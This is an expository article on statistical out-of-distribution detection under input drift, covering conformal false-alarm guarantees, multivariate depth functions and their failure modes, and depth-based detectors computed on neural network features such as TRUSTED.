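# Conformal and depth-based out-of-distribution detection under input drift

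## What an out-of-distribution alarm is and what it can promise

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that do not come from the distribution behind its past data. An OOD alarm scores how unusual each input looks and, when the score is too high, stops the input or passes it to a person. Statistical depth, which measures how central a point is in a multivariate dataset, supplies one such score. Conformal methods turn any such score into an alarm with a known rate of false alarms, provided that old and new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Drift, a change in the input distribution over time, breaks that condition.

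Suppose the developers of a car's traffic-sign classifier gathered their images by day, in European cities, with one model of camera. One day the car passes a lorry with a Chinese road sign on its side. Only that image is unusual. In October the owner starts commuting in the dark, or a garage fits a camera with a different lens. From then on, every image differs from those the developers gathered, although a stop sign is still a stop sign. Later, a government lowers the speed that a certain sign permits. The images don't change, but the classifier's old answer for that sign is now wrong.

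Night driving changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the relation between an input x and its correct label y, p(y|x). This is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a daytime vision model used at night. It also lists less obvious causes, such as a worn mounting that makes a sensor vibrate, a software module that expects Celsius and receives Fahrenheit, and a car built for American roads and imported to Britain. The new speed limit is a concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not. An alarm that uses only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of anything it computes from x stays the same, so detecting the shift requires new labels.

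The lorry and the new camera also call for different tests. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) define one test for whether a single input came from the original distribution and another for whether a window of inputs shares a distribution with a reference window. They consider single-input tests poorly suited to finding shifts. The result of one test does not imply the result of the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, in which case no shift has happened. And if the owner moves to a town with twice as many speed-limit signs, the distribution has shifted even though no single image looks strange.

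### A score, a threshold and two ways to be wrong

The operator of an alarm starts with reference data, which are past inputs assumed to be normal. A nonconformity score s is any function that gives an input a higher number the less it resembles the reference data. (Many papers flip the sign, so that high scores mean normal.) The alarm flags an input x when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ.

Let P be the distribution of normal inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, call a point an inlier if it comes from P and an outlier if it does not; "OOD input" here means the same as their "outlier". Two error rates follow, and it helps to see them next to each other:

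- false-alarm rate = Pr( s(X) > τ ) when X comes from P
- power against Q = Pr( s(X) > τ ) when X comes from some other distribution Q

The miss rate, the fraction of OOD inputs that the alarm lets through, is one minus the power. Raising the threshold τ lowers both the false-alarm rate and the power. Researchers often plot power against false-alarm rate over all thresholds and report the area under that curve, the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as stranger than a random inlier (ignoring ties), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

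False alarms waste money and try people's patience. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank that flags unusual transactions, where someone may have to review each alert by hand and perhaps call the customer. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a car that passes 10,000 ordinary signs in a month produces about 100 false alarms.

Statisticians treat the decision to flag an input x as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that x came from P, and flagging x means rejecting that hypothesis. The p-value of x is the probability that an inlier would score at least as high as x. If 2% of inliers would, the p-value is 0.02. A p-value is valid if, for every t between 0 and 1, the probability that an inlier gets a p-value of t or less is at most t. If the p-values are valid, flagging every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

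This p-value is not the probability that x is an inlier. To compute that probability, the operator would need to know how common OOD inputs are and how their scores are distributed, and the p-value uses neither.

### Why the order of the data matters

Nobody knows P exactly, so a conformal p-value ranks the new input's score among the scores of reference inputs that the operator held out. The ranking relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the data does not change their joint distribution.

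Suppose the operator has 99 past scores and one new score, with no ties. If all hundred are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so the chance that it is the highest is 1 in 100. This follows from counting the possible ranks, so it requires no assumption about the shape of P and holds whether the scoring method is good or bad.

Independent and identically distributed data (each draw from the same distribution, no draw affecting another) are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, when images are drawn at random from a finite archive without replacement, each draw changes what remains, so the draws are not independent. They are still exchangeable because every order is equally likely.

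A sequence with a trend is not exchangeable, even if its noise is independent from day to day. Suppose the score is the darkness of the road at five in the afternoon, measured daily from August to November, with some noise from clouds. Later readings tend to be darker than earlier ones, and a shuffle would destroy that pattern. If the days shorten fast enough relative to the noise, the 100th reading is nearly certain to be the darkest so far, whereas exchangeability would put the chance at 1 in 100. An alarm that goes off at each new record would then go off almost every evening, even though each evening would be normal for its date.

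### The guarantee covers false alarms and not misses

The false-alarm rate depends only on P, the distribution from which the reference data were sampled. Power depends on Q, which can be any distribution other than P, and the operator usually has neither a sample from Q nor a list of candidates for it. Conformal methods can therefore bound the false-alarm rate without a model of either distribution, but no comparable bound exists for the miss rate.

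One might hope that a sufficiently clever score would close the gap. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that it cannot. A score squeezes an image with thousands of dimensions into one number, so many different distributions over images yield the same distribution of numbers. Given a score, they build a Q that differs from P and produces exactly the same spread of scores. Every threshold then flags the same share of inputs from Q as from P, and the power equals the false-alarm rate, which is what random flagging would achieve. The proof allows the score to use perfect knowledge of P, so more reference data would not help. (It does need some inputs to share a score, which is hard to avoid when the inputs have many dimensions.)

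If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same ordinary daytime frame, the stream does not follow P, even though each image could have come from P. An alarm that judges images one at a time has no anomaly to detect, but a person comparing two consecutive frames would notice the problem immediately.

Attackers make this worse. Someone who can compute the score, or can probe the alarm often enough, can search for harmful inputs that score as more normal than most inliers. If they find a supply of such inputs, the alarm has zero power against that attack, even though its false-alarm guarantee still holds.

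Detection becomes possible once we restrict Q, and the theoretical argument is mostly about how severe the restriction has to be. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no learning theory of the problem holds for all distributions, and examines conditions under which detection can succeed. Zhang and colleagues show that if inliers and OOD inputs can occupy the same region of input space, no test separates them without error. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that ruling out overlap is not enough, because any finite sample of inliers is still compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and no single rule does well on all of them. If a known minimum distance separates the two regions, a detector can learn to tell them apart, though the number of samples it needs may have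 no limit fixed in advance. Also bounding the size of the inlier region provides that limit. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have such properties. That seems plausible, and it is a reason not to assume that a benchmark score carries over to a setting where nobody has checked for those properties.

Misses are easy to produce in practice. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether dogs could be detected by their distance from the training data in the network's internal features. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied stray ink on photographs of skin lesions, which are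 reddish. The same kind of distance score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. Most of the 40 methods tested did worse when the intrusion differed in colour from the region that the classifier relied on, although one might expect a more foreign colour to be easier to detect. An operator who had tested only with red ink would have badly overestimated how well the alarm detects ink. Despite these misses, a threshold set on exchangeable inliers would have kept its false-alarm rate in both studies.

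Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to specify a detector by its false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, rather than vaguely requiring it to be robust. This is sound advice, but the true-positive rate is meaningful only if the specification also states which OOD inputs it refers to.

### Which drifted inputs still count as inliers

So far we have called P "the distribution of normal inputs" without saying which inputs count as normal. Once inputs drift, someone has to decide which ones do.

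In the car example, two operators might test the same night-time image of a stop sign, using darkness as the score. The first operator's null hypothesis is that the image comes from the distribution of the developers' daytime images. Perhaps two in 1,000 such images are at least as dark, so the p-value is about 0.002, and an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate flags the image. The second operator's null hypothesis is that the image comes from the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, and the reference data are half day and half night. Perhaps 300 in 1,000 of these images are at least as dark, so the p-value is about 0.3 and the image passes. (The counts are invented for illustration.) Neither operator has made a mistake, because they are testing different hypotheses.

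Hodge and colleagues draw this distinction for safety engineering, separating the operational design domain, the conditions for which the makers specify the system, from the part of that domain the model has learned to cover. If the domain includes night but the training images do not, a night image is inside the domain but OOD for the model. An alarm built around the daytime null signals that the classifier is facing unfamiliar conditions, whereas one built around the domain null signals that the car has left its permitted conditions, so it will stay silent at night even if the classifier cannot read any signs.

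Researchers disagree about which shifts should raise an alarm. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the task "notoriously ill-defined". Much of the work on images wants an alarm only for semantic shift, the arrival of classes that were absent from the training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) made accepting covariate-shifted images an explicit part of the task. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) does the same, because a blurred image of a dog still shows a dog, and *COOkeD* (2025) does not flag changes of lighting, style or quality. In medical imaging, by contrast, the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts an image as OOD if it deviates far enough in image quality, acquisition protocol or patient group. Yang and colleagues also describe failure detection, which defines an input as in-distribution exactly when the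 model classifies it correctly. This definition may be closest to what an operator cares about, but checking it requires labels.

Even the distinction between a new class and a new style can be unclear. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier whose only classes are dogs and vehicles. If it has learned to tell animals from vehicles, a cat could be either a new class or an unusual animal.

Existing scores do not follow this convention. Yang and colleagues tested nine detection algorithms and found that modern detectors respond more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift. A simple zoom on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but it moved the image far towards the OOD end of two detectors' rankings. An operator who declares night images to be inliers must therefore include night images in the reference data. If those images score high, the threshold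 has to rise to accept them, and some inputs that the old threshold would have caught will also pass.

Drift also means that the operator has to revisit the choice of null hypothesis. If the operator fixes it at the date of sale, the alarm will flag more and more ordinary driving as seasons pass and garages swap cameras. If the operator keeps updating it to match recent inputs, images from a lens that fogs over during a year gradually count as normal, and the alarm doesn't go off even as signs become unreadable. Shorter days and a dirty lens can have much the same effect on a brightness or contrast score. Telling them apart requires information from outside the image stream, such as a maintenance log or a few new labels.

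## Depth functions: ranking points from the centre outward

With a single measurement, the very low and very high values are obviously the unusual ones. *Statistical depth meets computational geometry* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2015) describes how to rank such values from the outside inward. The smallest and largest get depth 1, the second smallest and second largest get depth 2, and so on up to the median. With two or more measurements, there is no smallest or largest point. A photograph of a road sign may have ordinary brightness and contrast, but in a combination that no reference image shows.

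A depth function extends the outside-in ranking to data of this kind. It takes a point x and a distribution P and returns a number D(x, P), which is higher the closer x is to the centre of P. Its negative, −D(x, P), is a nonconformity score. Since P is unknown, the operator computes an empirical depth by replacing P with the n reference points, each weighted 1/n.

### Five depth functions

Mozharovskyi and Valla (2024) estimate in *Anomaly detection using data depth* that statisticians have attempted up to a hundred definitions of depth and use about a dozen. Below, X is a random point from P, d is the number of measurements and u is a direction (a vector of length 1).

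- Mahalanobis depth = 1 / (1 + (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where μ is the mean of P and Σ its covariance matrix
- halfspace (Tukey) depth = the smallest value of Pr( uᵀX ≥ uᵀx ) over all directions u
- simplicial depth = Pr( x lies in the simplex with corners X₁, …, X₍d+1₎ ), where the corners are independent draws from P
- projection depth = 1 / (1 + O(x)), where O(x) is the largest value of |uᵀx − med(uᵀX)| / MAD(uᵀX) over all directions u
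- spatial depth = 1 − ‖ E[ (x − X) / ‖x − X‖ ] ‖

Mahalanobis depth uses the squared distance from x to the mean, measured in units of the data's spread in that direction. In the plane, the halfspace depth of x is the smallest share of the data that any line through x leaves on one side. Simplicial depth is the probability that a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) with corners drawn at random from the data contains x.

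Projection depth projects the data onto a line with direction u, so that each point becomes one number. It measures how far x lies from the median (med) of those numbers, in units of the MAD, the median distance from the median, and uses the direction in which x is most extreme. Spatial depth averages the unit vectors pointing from each data point towards x, and equals one minus the length of that average. At the centre the vectors cancel, so the depth is 1. Far outside the data they nearly all point the same way, so the average has a length close to 1 and the depth is close to 0.

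### Four properties

Zuo and Serfling (2000), in *General Notions of Statistical Depth Function*, ask that a depth function be bounded, never negative, and have four properties, which Regina Liu had introduced in 1990 for simplicial depth:

1. Affine invariance. Shifting, rotating, stretching or shearing the data and x together leaves the depth of x unchanged. A switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for reference data and new inputs alike, makes no difference.
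2. Maximality at the centre. If P is symmetric about a point, no other point is deeper.
3. Monotonicity. Moving away from the deepest point in a straight line never increases the depth.
4. Vanishing at infinity. The depth approaches zero as x moves infinitely far away.

Halfspace depth and projection depth have all four properties, even under a very broad notion of symmetry, which requires only that every halfspace containing the centre holds at least half the probability. Mahalanobis depth has them for symmetric distributions, provided that μ is the centre and that μ and Σ transform with the data.

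Simplicial depth has all four properties when P is continuous and symmetric, but it can fail on discrete distributions. Zuo and Serfling give the example of five equally likely values, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. In one dimension, simplicial depth is the chance that x lies between two random draws or coincides with one. That chance is 12/25 at x = 0.5 and 15/25 at x = 1, so the depth increases as x moves away from the centre. This matters in practice because reference data are always a finite set of points. *Which depth to use to construct functional boxplots?* (2024) also reports that, in one dimension, halfspace depth has all four properties for every distribution, whereas simplicial depth is guaranteed to have maximality and monotonicity only if no single value has positive probability.

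Spatial depth is not affine invariant. Rotating the data leaves it unchanged, but stretching one axis changes the directions from a point to the data, which determine its depth. Analysts can restore the invariance by first whitening the data, that is, applying a linear map that makes the covariance matrix the identity. Spatial depth is highest at the centre of a symmetric distribution and falls to zero at infinity, but it can increase along some rays from the deepest point.

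Some statisticians define depth by the four properties, as *Central subspace data depth* (2026) does, but *A Study of Functional Depths* (2015) reports disagreement about how much they matter. Mozharovskyi and Valla prefer a later list by Rainer Dyckerhoff, which drops maximality at the centre because that property refers to symmetric distributions, and real datasets are not symmetric.

### Different values, the same ranking

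Suppose P is a standard Gaussian (mean zero, variance 1 in every direction, no correlation) and x lies at distance 3 from the centre. Its Mahalanobis depth is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The halfspace that holds the least probability has its boundary at right angles to the line from the centre to x, so the halfspace depth is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 3, about 0.00135. The MAD of a standard normal variable is about 0.674, so the outlyingness O(x) is 3/0.674 ≈ 4.45, and the projection depth is 1/5.45 ≈ 0.18. The same arithmetic at other distances gives:

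| Distance from centre | Mahalanobis | Halfspace | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.159 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.00135 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.00003 | 0.14 |

The columns contain quite different numbers, but each falls as the distance grows, so all three depths put the points in the same order.

The agreement extends to every elliptical distribution, one whose density depends on x only through its Mahalanobis distance from the centre, so that points of equal density form ellipses (or ellipsoids). *Structural Properties and Convergence Results for Contours of Sample Statistical Depth Functions* (Zuo and Serfling, 2000) proves this by whitening the data, which turns the ellipses into circles and, by affine invariance, leaves the depths unchanged. Rotating the whitened distribution does not change it, so all points on one circle must have equal depth,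 and depth can depend only on distance from the centre. By monotonicity, depth never increases with that distance. The paper also shows that Mahalanobis, halfspace, simplicial and projection depth strictly decrease with distance, so points on different ellipses never tie.

An alarm that compares a new input's depth with the depths of reference inputs uses only the ranking. If the data were exactly elliptical and P were known, all four depths would therefore flag the same inputs, and the operator could use whichever is fastest to compute. Spatial depth would also flag the same inputs if the data were whitened first.

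We can relate a depth to a false-alarm rate only by comparing it with the depths of inliers. A halfspace depth of 0.00135, for example, is not a p-value. Under a standard Gaussian, a point at distance 3 from the centre has this depth in both two and ten dimensions. About 1.1% of points lie farther out in two dimensions, but about 53% do in ten, where a point at distance 3 is ordinary because many small deviations add up.

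### Skewed and contaminated reference data

Real reference data are rarely elliptical, so the choice of depth matters. Projection depth scales deviations on both sides of the median by the same measure of spread. If a measurement has a long upper tail and a short lower one, a suspicious value just below the short tail may get the same depth as an ordinary value in the long tail. Dyckerhoff's asymmetric projection depth avoids this by measuring spread only from deviations on the side where x lies. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Segaert (2016), in *Multivariate and functional classification using depth and distance*, instead divide x's deviation by the distance from the median to a boxplot's fence (the limit beyond which values are marked as outliers), which they extend on the side of the longer tail. Mozharovskyi and Valla tested the asymmetric version on 100 skewed inliers and 15 anomalies in the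 long tail. Ordinary projection depth still worked adequately, but the asymmetric version made the group of anomalies immediately visible.

Reference data that the operator assumes are normal may be contaminated with bad inputs. A single sufficiently extreme point can shift the usual mean and covariance matrix arbitrarily far. Mozharovskyi and Valla illustrate this with a simulated production line and two measurements per item. Given 500 clean reference items, Mahalanobis depth detected all four anomalies among the new ones, including one that separate limits on the two measurements had missed. They then imagined an early stage of production with only 25 items available, including the four anomalies. The anomalies inflated the covariance matrix so much that Mahalanobis depth, at the same threshold, classified all four as normal. Projection depth, which uses medians, still detected all four.

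Robust estimates of location and scatter protect Mahalanobis depth against contamination. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method searches for the subset of the data, of a fixed size above one half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is in effect the subset with the tightest ellipse. It then computes μ and Σ from that subset. The depth contours are still ellipses, so MCD does not correct for skew.

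Statisticians compare the robustness of estimates by their breakdown point, the share of bad data needed to move an estimate arbitrarily far. The ordinary mean has a breakdown point of zero. Zuo and Serfling report a breakdown point of 1/2 in large samples for the deepest point under projection depth, and 1/3 on typical data for the deepest point under halfspace depth.

### Zero depth outside the convex hull

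The convex hull of a set of points in the plane is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. If x lies outside the hull of the reference data, a line separates x from every reference point. The empirical halfspace depth of x is then zero, no matter how far x is from the hull. Empirical simplicial depth has the same defect, because no triangle with reference points as corners extends outside the hull.

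Einmahl, Li and Liu (2015), in *Bridging Centrality and Extremity*, give the probability that a new inlier falls outside the hull when the data are Gaussian. With 100 reference points, it is 8.8% in two dimensions and 21.7% in three. With 500, it is still 2.1% and 6.5%. Reference points on the hull also tie, all at depth 1/n, and among 500 Gaussian points in three dimensions there are about 32 of them on average.

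Einmahl and colleagues repair the depth with extreme-value statistics, the theory of how to extrapolate tails beyond the largest observation. In each direction u they project the data and x onto a line. If x is not far out on that line, they keep the ordinary count of points beyond it. Otherwise, they replace the count by a fitted power law:

estimated tail probability = (k/n) · (uᵀx / w)^(−α)

Here w is the projected value that exactly k reference points exceed, and α is the tail index, estimated from how quickly the largest distances in the sample thin out. The refined depth is the smallest tail probability over all directions, so near and far outliers no longer receive the same depth. Suppose n = 500, k = 50 and α = 3. If a point has depth 0.1, one twice as far from the origin has depth 0.1 · 2⁻³ = 0.0125, and one ten times as far has depth 0.0001.

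The theory requires tails that fall off as a power of distance, with the same exponent in all directions. The ratio of refined to true depth then approaches 1 even well outside the hull. Gaussian tails fall faster, so for Gaussian data Einmahl and colleagues used a more general tail formula. Its results were less accurate but still much better than those of the raw count. The analyst also has to choose k, which Einmahl and colleagues did by plotting the estimate against k and looking for the first stable stretch. The refined depth is only approximately affine invariant.

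They tested what this does to an alarm. The reference data were 500 points in two dimensions, the new data were 5,000 inliers, and the target false-alarm rate was 0.27%. Over 100 repetitions, the alarm based on raw halfspace depth produced far more false alarms than that. The reason is easy to see: it flagged every input with depth zero, and 2.1% of Gaussian inliers have depth zero, nearly eight times the target. The refined depth came close to 0.27%, both for Gaussian data and for an elliptical distribution with heavier tails. A classical test that assumes normality met the target only on the Gaussian data. (With conformal p-values, ties cost power instead of causing extra false alarms.)

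A simpler solution is to use a depth that stays positive everywhere, such as Mahalanobis or projection depth. Einmahl and colleagues object that such depths either rely on a parametric model or lack a dependable link between a depth contour and the probability inside it. The objection is weaker when the operator calibrates the alarm on held-out inliers, because calibration supplies that link. Hubert and colleagues offer a compromise, the bagdistance. The "bag" is the smallest halfspace-depth region that holds at least half the data. The bagdistance of x is the distance from the deepest point to x, divided by the distance from the deepest point to the edge of the bag in the same direction. In one of their illustrations, two points equally far from the deepest point have bagdistances of 7.43 and 0.62, because the data extend much farther in one direction than in the other.

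### The empty middle between two clusters

Two equally large Gaussian clusters in the plane, with unit variance and centres at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), have almost no data near the origin, where the density is less than a hundred-thousandth of its value at a cluster's centre. But every line through the origin has half the probability on each side, so the origin's halfspace depth is 0.5, the maximum for continuous data. The centre of the right-hand cluster has a halfspace depth of only 0.25, because a vertical line through it has only half of that cluster, or a quarter of the data, to its right. Mahalanobis depth and projection depth are both 1 at the origin, but about 0.51 and 0.5 respectively at the cluster's centre. An alarm based on any of these depths would treat the nearly empty region around the origin as the most normal.

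In the car example, the operator whose reference data are half day and half night may have such a distribution. A washed-out frame from a failing camera, with a brightness between those of day and night, could fall between the clusters and go undetected.

This follows from the definition of depth, so more reference data will not fix it. Zuo and Serfling consider two meanings of "centre". If it means the single deepest place, a depth function should largely ignore separate peaks. If each peak counts as a centre, points in the interior can have low depth and there is no longer one ranking from the centre outward. They chose the single centre. *Eikonal depth* (2022) adds that most classical depths have nested convex regions, and a convex region that contains both clusters also contains everything between them. A density estimate would follow the clusters, but Zuo and Serfling point out that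 one may as well call such a function a density rather than a depth.

If the reference data have class labels, the operator can compute depth separately for each class and use the highest value. In the example, the origin is at distance 5 from both clusters, so its Mahalanobis depth becomes 1/26, about 0.04, while each cluster's centre has depth 1. This works well when each class forms one cluster, but the problem returns when a class has two. Splitting the data also leaves fewer points per class, which makes zero halfspace depth more common. Hubert and colleagues note that a classifier which assigns each point to the class where it is deepest often produces ties for this reason, and that projection depth avoids them.

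Local depth needs no labels. *A local depth measure for general data* (2018) projects the data onto many lines and, on each line, considers only a window around x that contains a share β of the data. If F is the cumulative distribution on that line and λ is half the window's width, the local depth there is

(2/β²) · [F(x) − F(x − λ)] · [F(x + λ) − F(x)]

and the overall depth is the average over the lines. The value is at most 1/2, which it reaches when half the window's data lie on each side of x. Each cluster's centre can thus score highly. Unfortunately, so can the midpoint between two equal clusters, because its window widens until it takes in equal shares of both, and the formula again gives exactly 1/2. A window of fixed size avoids this. Agostinelli and Romanazzi proposed a local depth in 2011 that counts only simplices below a size limit, and hardly any small triangle with corners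 in the data covers an empty region. The analyst then has to choose the size limit, and too small a limit makes ordinary inliers in sparse regions look like outliers. Researchers have also tried lens depth with Fermat distance, which follows paths through dense data, on the features of neural networks.

### The cost of searching every direction

Mahalanobis depth needs little computation or storage. Computing the mean and the covariance matrix takes on the order of nd² + d³ steps, after which the operator can discard the reference data and store only d + d(d + 1)/2 numbers (65 for ten measurements). Spatial depth requires the operator to keep the reference data, but scoring each new input takes only one pass through them.

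According to Mozharovskyi and Valla, the best exact algorithm for halfspace depth in any dimension takes on the order of n^(d−1) log n steps for n reference points with d measurements each, and the one for simplicial depth takes n^(d+1) d³. With 1,000 reference points and ten measurements, halfspace depth would need more than 10²⁷ steps, which at a billion steps a second would take longer than the age of the universe. Researchers believe that the time needed to compute projection depth exactly also grows exponentially with dimension. Among the common depths, Mozharovskyi and Valla found none that is affine invariant, robust and exactly computable in polynomial time. Whitened spatial depth does not meet all three conditions either, because it needs a robust covariance matrix, and no known polynomial-time algorithm computes one exactly without further assumptions.

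Halfspace and projection depth both depend on the worst direction for x, which people approximate by trying a limited number of random directions and keeping the worst. This can overestimate the depth but never underestimate it, because the true worst direction may not be among those tried. An outlier then looks more central than it is. This happens easily in high dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the typical component of a random direction along any given direction is about 1/√50, or 0.14, so a deviation along one particular axis is easy to miss.

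Mozharovskyi and Valla measured the effect for projection depth on 1,000 points, of which 5% were anomalies clustered along the direction in which the inliers vary least. In ten dimensions, a refined search, which concentrates near the best directions found so far, separated the anomalies perfectly with 200 directions and took less than 20 seconds for all 1,000 points on a single processor core. Random search improved with more directions, but using 5,000 directions took up to 500 seconds. In 50 dimensions, random search failed, while the Nelder–Mead method, a standard derivative-free optimiser, had partial success. Computing depth against a random subset of the reference data also saved time and did not immediately reduce accuracy.

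Hubert and colleagues choose directions less arbitrarily. They pick d data points at random, lay a hyperplane through them and take the direction perpendicular to it, repeating this 250d times. Because the data determine the directions, the approximation stays affine invariant. For 1,000 points in five dimensions and a sample of 100, computing their skew-adjusted projection depth took about 0.05 seconds and computing the bagdistance took about 0.43 seconds.

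### Projection and halfspace depth on simulated anomalies

Mozharovskyi and Valla also compared projection depth with halfspace depth, the two favourites among robust, affine-invariant depths. They drew 90 inliers from a correlated Gaussian in the plane and added a tight cluster of ten anomalies off to the side, in the direction of the inliers' smaller spread. They computed depth from all 100 points, so the anomalies contaminated the reference data. Any threshold between about 0.15 and 0.19 on projection depth separated all ten anomalies from all 90 inliers, but no threshold on halfspace depth came close to doing so.

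The outermost inliers lie on the convex hull of the data and have depth 1/100, the lowest value a reference point can have. An anomaly inside its own small cluster has other anomalies beyond it, so it is at least as deep as those inliers and often deeper, which explains the failure. Simplicial depth also failed on the same data.

In a second set-up they added 25 scattered anomalies, about as far from the centre as the cluster but in all directions. Projection depth recovered all 35 anomalies. Halfspace depth now detected most of them (they give no exact number), despite the heavier contamination. It did better because the scattered anomalies happened to surround the inliers, which left fewer inliers on the hull. An operator can't count on anomalies being arranged this way.

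The labels were known in both set-ups, so the results evaluate the ranking, not the choice of a threshold. Mozharovskyi and Valla also say they designed their examples to illustrate the advantages of depth.

Some of their other experiments used separate test data. In one, they trained on 700 points in 10 or 20 dimensions, with distant anomalies making up 5% to 45% of the points. Projection depth ranked every test anomaly below every test inlier at every contamination level. An autoencoder, a neural network that flags inputs it reconstructs badly, mostly failed once contamination exceeded 10%. In another experiment, the training data had a cluster of anomalies to the left of the inliers, and the test data had both that cluster and a new one to the right. Projection depth gave both clusters similarly low values. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training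 data, caught only the new cluster because it had learned the old one as normal.

The results on 40 real datasets are less clear. Mozharovskyi and Valla flagged as many inputs as there were anomalies and measured the share of flagged inputs that were anomalous. Projection depth was best or joint best among seven detectors on 20 datasets, and one of the autoencoders matched that count. (Their text says 21, apparently because it includes a dataset on which every detector scored zero.) Those counts look inflated, because all seven detectors scored exactly 100% on each of the seven datasets where anomalies make up more than a third of the data, which is more likely an artefact of the scoring than a real result. Without those datasets, projection depth was best or joint best on 13 of 33. On "Wilt" it scored 54.1%, against 38.8% for the runner-up, the local outlier factor, which compares the density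 around a point with the density around its neighbours. On "cover" the local outlier factor scored 78.6% and projection depth 10.7%.

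## Depth scores computed inside neural networks

A depth function takes a fixed-length list of numbers, so sentences must be converted into such lists before they have a mean or covariance matrix. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is already a list of 3,072 numbers, but pixel values are a poor guide to resemblance. Moving a stop sign slightly to the left in the frame changes many pixels without affecting the meaning. Painting over one digit of a speed limit does change the meaning, even though most of the pixels stay the same.

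Researchers therefore usually compute depth from features, the numbers that a trained network produces in its inner layers. *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) states the underlying assumption that, in a well-trained network, similar inputs should have similar features, each class should form its own cluster, and unfamiliar inputs should land far from every cluster. This assumption failed for the dogs that Li and colleagues could barely distinguish from cats. A depth function cannot recover a difference between inputs if the features don't preserve it.

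Raw pixels can be enough for computing a depth when the images are simple. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi (2025), in *Data Depth as a Risk*, computed a depth directly from the pixels of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The garments are centred and about the same size, so a given pixel shows roughly the same part of the garment in each picture.

### From an input to a score

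A depth-based detector needs no change to the network's training. It typically works as follows:

1. Run the input x through the network and record the feature vectors z₁, …, z_L from its L layers.
2. Choose which layers to use. Many detectors use only the last one or two, where the features are most specialised for the classifier's task.
3. Note the class that the network predicts, and compute how deep x's features lie among those of training inputs from that class.
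4. If several layers are in use, combine them into one score, and flag x if the score is too low.

Computing depth per class avoids treating the empty space between two classes as the centre of the data. Comparing an input only with its predicted class also saves time, since a classifier may have a thousand classes.

A detector can combine layers before or after scoring. Earlier detectors often scored each layer separately, then used examples of OOD inputs to fit a weight for each score. These weights suit the examples but may fail on other kinds of OOD input, which is a problem because the detector is meant to catch unexpected inputs. The next two methods need no OOD examples.

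### TRUSTED and integrated rank-weighted depth

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, built a detector for text classifiers called TRUSTED. It works with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. All layers of the transformers they used output vectors of the same length, so TRUSTED can simply average them:

x̄ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_L) / L

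It computes the same average for each training text that the classifier puts in the same class as x. The score is the depth of x̄ among these averages.

The depth function is the integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth:

D(x, P) = average over all directions u of min{ F_u(uᵀx), 1 − F_u(uᵀx) }

Here F_u(t) is the probability that uᵀX is at most t. In each direction u, the formula takes the smaller of the shares of the data on either side of x. Halfspace depth is the minimum of this share over all directions, whereas IRW depth is the average, which doesn't require searching for the worst direction. The detector approximates this average using m random directions, which takes on the order of m·n·d steps for n reference points with d features each.

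The averaging matters because feature vectors have many dimensions. The base version of BERT, one of the encoders in the experiments, has 768 features per layer. If these followed a standard Gaussian distribution, practically every new inlier would fall outside the convex hull of any reference set one could collect, so its empirical halfspace depth would be zero. A typical inlier would have an IRW depth of about 0.25, half the maximum of 0.5. The depth would fall to about 0.15 for a point twice as far from the centre and about 0.03 for one ten times as far.

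IRW depth also needs no covariance matrix, whereas Mahalanobis depth requires the inverse of one, which is hard to estimate when there are many features and few examples. But because it ignores the covariance, IRW depth is not affine invariant, and this can reverse a ranking. For example, if two independent Gaussian features have mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1, the point (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the centre, while (0, 5) is five standard deviations out along the narrow axis. Mahalanobis depth gives them 0.5 and 0.04, but IRW depth gives them about 0.18 and 0.27, ranking the outlier as more central. This happens because the wide axis accounts for most of the spread along most random directions, so the outlier does not stand out in those projections.

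Colombo and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on four datasets: two of film reviews, one of newsgroup posts and one of questions sorted by type. The OOD texts came from the other datasets in this group and from four more collections, including image captions and sentences from a translation benchmark. Detectors are usually tested on a single trained model, but the team varied the random seed and saved each model at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. They evaluated over 51,000 configurations, counting all variants of the detectors.

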